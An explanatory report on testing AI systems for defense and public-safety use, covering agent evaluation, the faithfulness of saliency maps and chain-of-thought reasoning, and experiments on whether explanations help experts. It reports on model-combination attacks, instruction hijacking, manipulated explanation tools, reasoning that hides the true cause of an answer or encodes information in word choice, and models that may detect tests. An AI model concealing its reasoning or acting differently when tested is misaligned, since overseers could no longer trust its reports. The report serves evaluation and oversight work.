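| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text, so one agent's output becomes another's unforeseen input |
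| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | The agent works fast, changes over time and hands tasks to other agents |

The paper illustrates the first assumption with an agent that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main force, an hour before an attack. A tester who sorts behavior into classes might put both under "unit reassigned" and test only one.

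Another scenario shows how test evidence can go out of date unnoticed. An agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own unmarked guesses. The next officer cannot tell which contacts a sensor detected and which the agent inferred. The agent now acts on material that did not exist when testers examined the agent, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has updated the software.

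Combining models can also undermine safety tests. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who combined them got harmful results 43% of the time.

### Software and people strain the same assumptions

Many of these weaknesses existed before agents did. Ordinary programs rely on outside services that change without notice, and they can behave differently as their databases fill up. Engineers test assembled software because parts that work separately can fail together. CAISI describes hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers can often fix this in ordinary software by handling the two separately, but this is much harder with language-model agents, which generally receive both as a single input.

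A system that breaks the assumptions in the table is not necessarily unfit for use, because human teams would break most of them too. The county's dispatchers remember last night's calls, interpret priorities in their own way, consult whomever they like and pass on summaries that colleagues misread. No tester could list everything they might do. The county still employs them because it trains them, limits their authority, supervises them and holds them responsible.

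An agent may need tighter limits than a person. Supervisors know from experience the mistakes tired or confused people make, but they have much less experience with agents. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a planted instruction that works on one copy may work on them all, whereas two human dispatchers might react differently. An agent can also do more damage before anyone notices.

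In other respects, agents are easier to test than people. A tester can erase an agent's memory, restore it to an earlier state and run the same night shift a thousand times, which is impossible with a human dispatcher.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that several assumptions were already weak for machine learning and for human supervision of automated systems. They did no experiments, and inferred that agents weaken these assumptions further from descriptions of agents and test methods. They also relied on public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. Their argument gives testers good reason to explain why a result should hold in the field, but it does not show how much performance usually changes between testing and service. Measuring that would require comparing agents' test scores with their later performance in service.

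### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues doubt that public evidence can support a general claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims, which testers could support if the methods mature:

- On specifiability, the agent is trustworthy for a stated role and setting, testers can recognize unsafe or invalid steps even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
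- On stability, testers can distinguish a real change in behavior from normal variation, trace it to its cause and judge whether it was justified, and get corrections to every part of the system in time.
- On composability, testers can measure how the assembled system departs from tests of its parts, observe the messages between agents, trace failures and the spread of errors, and detect behavior that appears only in the whole.

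The claim about explicit rules is probably the easiest to support. The county could have an ordinary program block any message to anyone not on an approved list, whatever the agent's reasons for sending it. A tester can check that program thoroughly without predicting the agent's behavior. However, the method works only for rules that someone can write precisely, such as "contact only listed stations", and not for rules like "contact the most suitable station".

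Recognizing bad steps is harder because a single run can involve hundreds of steps. Testers often ask another language model to judge the record. In the first test that compared such judges with expert markings, none did well on every type of task. Other researchers found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to flagging runs for human review than to certifying an agent.

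To detect changes over time, the county could keep an unchanged copy of the agent that testers approved, periodically give it and the working agent the same sample of real incidents, and compare their actions. A difference larger than the normal variation between runs would suggest that the working agent's accumulated memory had changed its behavior. The county could test this by altering or removing particular memories and running the incidents again. It would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement, since an agent that has learned which camera gives false alarms should behave differently from one that has not.

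Many of these methods exist only in recent research papers, and nobody has validated them in military command. Richard and colleagues propose assigning the remaining uncertainty to a named owner and stating the conditions under which evidence expires. They make no claims about supervisability, because that would require experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the agent's performance.

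## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

A dispatcher will probably accept an outline around smoke as the explanation for an alert, even if the invented county's camera model reacted to a fire engine nearby. A model that relies on fire engines will miss fires that no crew has reached yet, so the tester needs to know what caused the alert.

### What a test bed can ask for

A test bed can ask a system for several kinds of explanation:

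- Image regions: a saliency map colors each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. The county's outline is a simple version.
- Influential features: a widely used program called LIME queries a model about slightly altered copies of a case, fits a simple formula to the answers and reports how much each feature counted. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change that would have altered the output.
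- Similar past cases: software estimates which training examples most influenced a decision, or shows typical members of a category.
- Stated reasons: a language model writes out why it gave its answer.
- An admission of limits: the system reports that a picture is too dark to judge, or shows something it was not built to recognize.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) gives NIST's specification for explainable systems. An explainable system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"). Its intended users can understand these explanations ("meaningful"), which correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy", or faithfulness). The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output ("knowledge limits").

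An explanation's accuracy is separate from the decision's. The county's model could correctly detect a fire but give an inaccurate explanation for its alert. It could also mistake fog for smoke and correctly outline the fog as what triggered the alert, which would help the dispatcher spot the mistake.

The principles can conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which everyone understands but which doesn't explain why forecasters issued it. A tester therefore has to decide how much detail the user needs before judging whether an explanation is accurate enough.

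To test knowledge limits, the county could mix in blurred pictures and pictures from indoor cameras, then count how often the model declines to judge. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on evaluating this principle. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) later tested language models on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. Most of the reasoning models noted early in their written reasoning that information might be missing, but they declined to answer only a small proportion of the questions. A tester should therefore count refusals, since a doubt expressed only in the reasoning doesn't stop a wrong answer from reaching the user.

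### Removing and restoring what mattered

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures how persuasive it is. To measure faithfulness, a tester can remove whatever the explanation says mattered and see whether the output changes:

1. The tester records the model's score for the original picture.
2. The software covers the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, a few percent at a time, and records the score after each step.
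3. It repeats this with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.
4. It then starts from a fully covered picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall faster in step 2 than in step 3 and recover quickly in step 4. Suppose the invented county's model gives a picture a 0.92 probability of fire. Covering the outlined smoke lowers this to 0.85, but covering an equal area around the fire engine lowers it to 0.20, so the outline misses the area that affects the score more.

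Restoring features catches some cases that removing them misses. If either smoke or flames is enough to trigger an alert, covering the smoke in a picture that shows both doesn't stop the alert, even though the model uses smoke. Restoring only the smoke to a fully covered picture would bring the alert back.

Covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the pictures the model was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Phillips and colleagues describe a version in which researchers remove the pixels an explanation marks as important, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Retraining avoids the problem but produces a different model, so the result shows whether those pixels contain useful information, not whether the original model used it.

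### Randomizing the model

If someone destroys what a model has learned, a faithful explanation of its output should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They made a saliency map for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights in its last layer with random numbers and made a new map for the same image. They then worked back through the network, randomizing more of it each time, until nothing it had learned remained.

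Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same map even after 17 stages of randomization. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using any model. An analyst could have admired such a map for neatly tracing a bird's outline, even though the map revealed nothing about the classifier. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

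The result for a method called Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation between the pixels' scores fell to zero almost immediately. Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop in correlation once the last layer was random.

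In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The model had learned nothing general about the pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Researchers have since applied randomization to object detectors, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), and to a newer type of image classifier, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing. Failing isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and that guided backpropagation passes on specially designed pictures.

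### Planting a known cause

Those pictures also allowed a stricter test, because each contained more than one object and the researchers chose which one determined the label. They trained one model to label pictures by a shape and another to label them by a digit. The maps highlighted the object each model had learned to use.

The county's tester could train a copy of the camera model on pictures labeled "fire" whenever they contain a fire engine, with or without smoke. The tester would first check that removing the engine stops the alert, to confirm that the copy had learned this rule. If the outline then fell on the engine in 45 of 50 test pictures, the explanation method would have found the true cause 90% of the time. The TrojAI models with backdoors could be used the same way, since the testers know each trigger.

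### Saliency tools in the defense department's software

JATIC, the US defense department's collection of AI testing software, includes the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which makes saliency maps. The toolkit grew out of a DARPA program on explainable AI, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. It favors methods that need no access to a model's internals because, as XAITK's documentation points out, testers may not have that access. But a tester who has only those methods' outputs cannot randomize the model's weights.

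OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* explains the procedure for object detectors. The software repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and runs the detector on it, then gives each pixel a score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the detector failed whenever that pixel was covered, and 0 means covering the pixel made no difference. A negative score means the detection is less likely when the pixel is visible.

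Because these scores come from the detector's outputs, the maps have a firmer basis than an edge detector's, but they still depend on the settings. The tutorial's map of a detected person is noisy with 200 masks. With 1,000, it is easier to see that the face, arms and foot matter. Small objects need more masks. Each mask requires a run of the model, so OpenTeams recommends choosing a few interesting pictures, such as those on which an attack succeeded. At 1,000 masks per picture, the 300 event images in the invented blind test would require 300,000 runs.

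The color of the masks matters too. Black masks may have little effect on a detector that looks for white objects against a dark background, while white masks could look like the objects. OpenTeams recommends the average gray of the dataset. That might be a poor choice for the county, since a gray patch above a roof could look like smoke.

The toolkit's only listed score for a finished map is entropy, which XAITK's *v0.13.0* release introduced. XAITK's *Entropy* page says it measures how much information a map contains. The calculation doesn't involve the model. A map that highlights smoke on the left of a picture has the same entropy as its mirror image, which highlights whatever is on the right. The documentation for Xplique, another toolkit, says that a similar score evaluates only the explanation, whereas fidelity metrics also need the model. A JATIC user who wants to know whether a map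 is faithful would have to add a removal test or a planted cause. OpenTeams says that interpreting the maps generally requires human judgment.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

Many explanation tools work by feeding a model altered inputs, which a dishonest vendor can exploit. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a wrapper around a biased model detected the unusual inputs that LIME generates and applied a different rule to them. Suppose a lender's model rejects real applicants because of their race. The wrapper leaves every decision about a real applicant unchanged but decides LIME's altered applications by income. LIME then reports that income was the main factor, although the model still rejects real applicants because of their race.

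"Fairwashing" means building simpler models that roughly imitate the original but are much fairer, then presenting them as the explanation. An explanation can therefore match most of a model's outputs and still hide the reason for the important ones.

The county's vendor could in principle do something similar with gray masks, which never appear in real footage. A test that used photographs of the same street with and without a fire engine would be harder to cheat, because both pictures would look like ordinary input.

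### Whether language models state their real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To check whether it is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought included such hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39%.

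In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training predicted this rate better than model size did. Three automated marking methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

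A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a hint. The models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. Mentioning a hint isn't quite the same as admitting to having followed it, so these figures may overstate how often the reasoning discloses the hint's influence. The gap between reasoning and answers matters to the county because its dispatchers would see only the short final text.

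Hint tests look for one kind of omission. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer predicts the model's answers without the explanation and then with it. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. Suppose an observer correctly predicts the invented camera model's response to 70 of 100 altered pictures, and 79 after reading its explanations. NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A score of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

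Mayne and colleagues used other language models as observers and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in age. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, but 5% to 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

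Even a perfect explanation may not get a perfect score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a model's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that testers should account for this variation and not treat a single run's output as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend a set of tests because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways:

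- A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
- It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words don't reflect that computation. Testers can alter or cut the text and see whether the answer gets worse as expected.
- It may encode information in its choice of words. Testers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

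Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests by October 2026. Anthropic's internal tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of previous models, and less faithful in some scenarios. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model's explanations are more faithful, and would need to test the version it plans to use.

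### Causes that nobody planted

One objection to all these tests is that testers usually have no correct explanation to compare with. Nobody can look up the true reason for a camera model's alert, and researchers infer a language model's internal computation from its behavior. Testers who plant a cause in a test model know the correct explanation for that model, but a method that finds planted causes may not find natural ones.

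Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, provide evidence that this worry is justified. They tested three kinds of tool that translate a language model's internal activity into words or concepts. In earlier studies, such tools had helped investigators uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In this study, an AI agent used the tools to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's natural behavior. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over those it made from reading the conversation alone.

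A planted quirk often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which makes it easy to notice. A natural cause is usually something already in the prompt. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behavior but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

The researchers found out which edits mattered by trying them. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names were causing most of the errors. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

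This shows what changes a model's behavior without requiring anyone to know its internal computation. However, Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviors with a clear cause that they could reproduce, so their results may not apply to less clear-cut ones. An edit also can't settle some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected the test without revealing this in its output. The county's question about fire engines is simpler, because a tester can park an engine in view of a camera on a day with no fire and see whether the model sends an alert.

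## Experiments on whether explanations help human experts

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, and only an experiment with people can show whether it does. Some agencies still consider explanations essential because they have too little data to rely on a test score.

### Why some agencies want explanations

Analysts who look for signs of secret nuclear weapons programs have few past cases for training or testing a model. In *Explainable AI* (2021), Mark Greaves of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) contrasts this with Amazon, which has masses of data and loses little if it recommends the wrong lawn mower. He says a model for nuclear nonproliferation must at least provide explanations, so that experts can check its conclusions and correct for gaps in its training. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which funds this work, adds that the data are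 noisy and vary in trustworthiness (NNSA, 2021).

Sparse data also limit what a test can establish. If a model is right about all 12 known cases, its true error rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An analyst therefore needs some other reason to believe its answer on a new case.

CALYPSO, a grid security project that Sandia National Laboratories announced in August 2026, is meant to explain the root causes of attacks on energy systems and show how confident the model is, so that operators eventually trust its predictions. But trust alone is a risky goal, because operators who trust a model more may also accept more of its mistakes.

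### What a sound experiment includes

Participants in these experiments should be people who would use the system in their work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

Participants should also make the same kind of decision they make at work. Researchers sometimes substitute a proxy task, such as asking people to predict the model's answer. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues found that results from proxy tasks did not predict results from real tasks.

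At least three conditions are necessary:

- Experts work without AI, which shows whether the system helps at all.
- Experts see the AI's answer alone.
- Experts see the answer with an explanation. Comparing this with the answer alone isolates the effect of the explanation.

A tester can include an experimental condition in which the explanations are nonsense. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI system's recommended insulin doses without telling the doctors. If experts do as well with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

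The experiment must include cases where the AI is wrong. A good model makes few mistakes, so testers usually have to add more. However, participants who see many mistakes may become more careful than they would be at work. One solution is to run a separate round with a realistic share of errors.

Testers can assign each participant to one condition or several. *Sage Advice?*, by Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, reports a spam-detection experiment in which the same people judged emails with and without explanations. This design keeps differences in skill between groups from affecting the comparison, but people may learn about the model from its explanations and use that knowledge when they see none.

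The main outcomes are decision accuracy and appropriate reliance. Testers should record stated trust separately, because trust and performance can move in opposite directions.

### When trust rises and decisions get worse

Suppose the hypothetical county shows its dispatchers 200 alerts, 100 correct and 100 wrong. A dispatcher decides correctly when they accept a correct alert or reject a wrong one.

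| Condition | Correct alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85 | 40 | 85 + 60 = 145 |
| With explanations | 95 | 60 | 95 + 40 = 135 |

The dispatchers report more trust in the system when it gives explanations. They accept 10 more correct alerts but also 20 more wrong ones, so they make 10 fewer right decisions overall. A county that looked only at the trust questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the explanations had worked.

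If the 200 decisions are independent, chance could easily produce a difference of ten in the total, but it is much less likely to produce the changes in the two acceptance rates. Reporting the rates separately therefore gives stronger evidence and more detail.

It also lets the county estimate how explanations would affect decisions with a different mix of correct and wrong alerts. Explanations add ten right decisions per 100 correct alerts and remove 20 per 100 wrong ones. If these rates held, explanations would increase the total number of right decisions only when more than two-thirds of alerts were correct. In the earlier calculation for the county's cameras, only 31% of alerts were correct.

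The total also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If ignoring a real event is ten times as bad as sending a crew to a false alarm, the weighted total falls from 15 × 10 + 40 = 190 without explanations to 5 × 10 + 60 = 110 with them. The explanations then help, although sending a crew to every alert would do better still, with a total of 100.

None of these figures shows whether the dispatchers changed their minds because of the AI. They may have accepted a correct alert because they could see the fire for themselves. To find out, a tester asks for a decision before and after the advice and calculates two measures that Raees and Papangelis trace to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

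Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed to match correct advice / all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose the dispatchers, looking at the pictures without alerts, recognize 80 of the 100 real events and dismiss 70 of the 100 scenes with no event. If the advice never turns a right decision wrong when it is correct, or a wrong one right when it is wrong, the measures come out as follows:

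| Condition | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 5 / 20 = 25% | 60 / 70 = 86% |
| With explanations | 15 / 20 = 75% | 40 / 70 = 57% |

The explanations make dispatchers much more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In their first decisions, made without the model, the dispatchers were right 150 times, more than in either condition with it. The model could still be useful because dispatchers can't watch every camera, but its alerts do not improve their judgment of a picture they are already looking at.

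Asking for an initial decision is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think for themselves before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps, so they may underestimate over-reliance on systems that show their answer immediately, as the county's would.

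### DARPA's explainable AI program

DARPA began a four-year program on explainable AI in May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe tests in which analysts decided which of an AI system's findings to report, and others in which operators decided which tasks to give an autonomous vehicle or other machine.

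The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, prepared a template for the teams' first experiments. It had four conditions:

1. People use the new system with explanations.
2. They use the same system without explanations.
3. They use it with only part of each explanation.
4. They use a leading system that cannot explain itself.

The last condition matters because a team might have to give up some accuracy to make its model explainable. If people do better with the new system's explanations than without them, but worse than with the ordinary system, the agency is better off with the ordinary system. None of the four conditions had people work without AI, so the template could not show whether the AI helped.

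The teams measured users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance and trust. They could test understanding by asking users to predict what the system would do next. The evaluator set the framework, but the teams chose their own test problems and ran the experiments, so they had some room to pick tasks that suited their own systems.

The program's experiments involved about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's manager. About 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's crowd-work site, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most of the evidence therefore probably comes from people without professional knowledge of the task.

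Turek's conclusions were mixed. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need the help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The slides don't report how large these effects were.

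One project helped radiologists understand a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its software showed them similar examples from the model's training data. The radiologists were better at predicting the model's answer than at identifying a collapsed lung. This is good evidence that they understood the model, but not that understanding it helped them diagnose patients correctly.

Explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a system than for making decisions with it. Oregon State University reports that its DARPA-funded researchers gave participants an after-action review, a structured procedure the military uses to work out what happened on a mission and why. Participants who used a version designed for AI found far more faults, and found them more consistently. The researchers concluded that people need a structured process to get the most from explanation tools.

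### Experiments with clinicians

Most of the controlled experiments with professionals come from medicine. The table shows how diagnostic accuracy changed in three of them, in percentage points, compared with clinicians working without AI.

| Participants and AI | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 |
| 101 radiologists, list of five possible diagnoses | +5.0 | +2.5 |
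| 35 neurosurgeons, map of influential pixels | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| 457 hospital clinicians, ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| 457 hospital clinicians, deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The radiology experiment has the most favorable result for explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, either unaided or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only an answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

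Part of that gap may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only an answer. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all formats, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They note that this restriction also removes the cases where the AI's support made a larger difference.

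Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot GPT-4's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with showing doctors a list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, doctors who saw its reasoning followed its answer 30% of the time, and doctors who saw only an answer followed it 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw the list followed the top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. A list may encourage doctors to choose among its options and forget that the right diagnosis may be missing.

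The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the whole rise to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on decisions. Of the 6 percentage points gained, 5.2 came with the prediction, so readers of such reviews should check whether each study included a condition with AI but no explanation.

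The experiment with 457 clinicians tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the causes of patients' breathing failure. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations reduced the loss to 9.1. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations might have given some protection, but not enough to cancel the harm.

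Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that Ud Din and colleagues class as showing harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions.

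More detailed explanations don't necessarily help. In a study of 28 clinicians who worked on breast cancer cases, increasing the complexity of the explanations made them harder to understand, had no effect on trust and lowered diagnostic accuracy. In the two studies where explanations improved safety, they were designed to challenge the user, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments.

The evidence is thin, although the field has grown quickly. Thirty-three of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as at high risk of bias, mainly because the samples were small.

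### Novices, experts and very accurate models

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia compared novices and experts on work related to nuclear inspections. They asked people to find the curved cooling towers typical of many nuclear plants in photographs that also showed windmills, smokestacks and other structures. Some participants saw boxes around supposed towers, and these outputs were right 80% of the time.

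Correct outputs helped both groups. When the output was wrong, novices did worse than novices with no AI, but the laboratory's nuclear fuel experts did no worse than without it. The expert group was small, so the finding is tentative. Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices with unfamiliar equipment. The county's dispatchers may likewise behave like novices when telling smoke from fog, even if they are experts at sending crews.

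In another Sandia experiment, people searched for a letter T among similar shapes. They were right 79% of the time unaided and did better with a simulated AI, even when the AI was right only half the time. As the AI became more accurate, people made better decisions overall but noticed fewer of its remaining mistakes. They also responded faster, which suggests that they had stopped searching carefully.

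People found missed targets harder to catch than false detections, because they could dismiss a false detection by looking inside the box but had to search the whole picture to find a missed target. Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend tuning models to miss fewer targets, even if that causes more false alarms. NIST's public-safety test instead penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. The better choice for the county depends partly on how quickly its dispatchers can dismiss a false alert.

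These two experiments varied the AI's accuracy, not its explanations. They are still relevant to the county's outline, which draws a dispatcher's eye to one part of the picture, as a box does. An outline can help a dispatcher reject a false alert, but it cannot help with a fire that triggers no alert.

Experiments with laypeople have also produced mixed results. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that visual explanations improved people's decisions about wild mushrooms and made their trust in the AI more appropriate. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that people considered AI more useful on two of three tasks when they could interact with its explanations, but they made no better decisions than with fixed explanations and agreed with wrong predictions just as often. *Exploring the impact of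 explainable AI* reports that the evidence on explanations that list influential features is inconclusive.

### Whether to require explanations

One argument for making explanations a condition of use is that analysts are responsible for their conclusions. An analyst who reports a secret weapons program has to defend that conclusion to others, and the model's output alone is a poor defense. Turek's slides list regulators among the people who need explanations, because regulators have to judge whether decisions are defensible and follow the rules.

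Supporters of explanations can also point to cases where experts have no other way to check an answer. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) argues that explanations are critical in poorer countries because doctors there often cannot order a confirming test. Greaves makes a similar argument about nuclear data. In both cases, the expert knows things that the model does not, and an explanation may show where that knowledge applies.

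People who consider tested performance sufficient reply that we rely on many things we do not understand. PNNL's own article makes this point about doctors and car mechanics, and says that nobody needs to know how a model sorts pictures of cats and dogs if it does so flawlessly. If the county can test its model on thousands of representative images, the test directly measures what the county cares about. An explanation can also be wrong, and may persuade a dispatcher to accept a bad alert.

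The experiments support much of this reply. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning, so doctors who overrode its advice did more harm than good on average. But this argument depends on a representative test, and the collapsed-lung devices showed that agencies can't assume they have one.

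The disagreement is therefore partly about how much good test data an agency can get. Nuclear analysts cannot wait for thousands of real cases, but they can sometimes simulate them. According to NNSA, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory used physics and chemistry to generate training data for a model that identifies materials on the ground from the air. The model then worked on real data with unfamiliar materials and weather. Simulated cases could extend a test in the same way, but they would contain only the complications their makers thought of.

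An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the expert can check it against something other than the model. A dispatcher can judge an outlined patch of smoke in seconds by looking at it. An analyst who reads that "unusual procurement patterns" raised a country's risk score learns very little unless the system also shows the purchases.

Methods other than explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis found that cognitive forcing and second opinions helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but several common kinds of explanation had no effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI system in a fictional medical task. An agency whose only aim is to prevent over-reliance might do better with these methods than with explanations.

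It is harder to settle by experiment whether accountability requires explanations, because an agency may want a record of reasons even if the record never improves a decision. The agency can keep that record without showing it to the person making the decision. The county could store each explanation for investigators and show dispatchers only the picture and the alert, unless a test found that the explanation helped them.

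The county would need about 385 decisions on wrong alerts in each condition for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong alerts that dispatchers accept. It would need more if the same few dispatchers made all the decisions.

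## Trials under operating conditions and records after fielding

An experiment with stored pictures can show whether dispatchers accept too many wrong alerts, but it leaves out most of what happens in a dispatch room, which an operational trial includes. In the invented county, the model would watch live cameras for several weeks while the dispatchers also handled phone calls and radio traffic. The fire department would light small test fires without telling the dispatchers when.

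Suppose testers light 12 fires. The model sends alerts for 11, and the dispatchers send a crew to 8. Two of the other three alerts scroll off the screen during a busy hour, and a dispatcher dismisses the third because the same camera has sent false alarms all evening. A test on stored images would have counted all three as successes.

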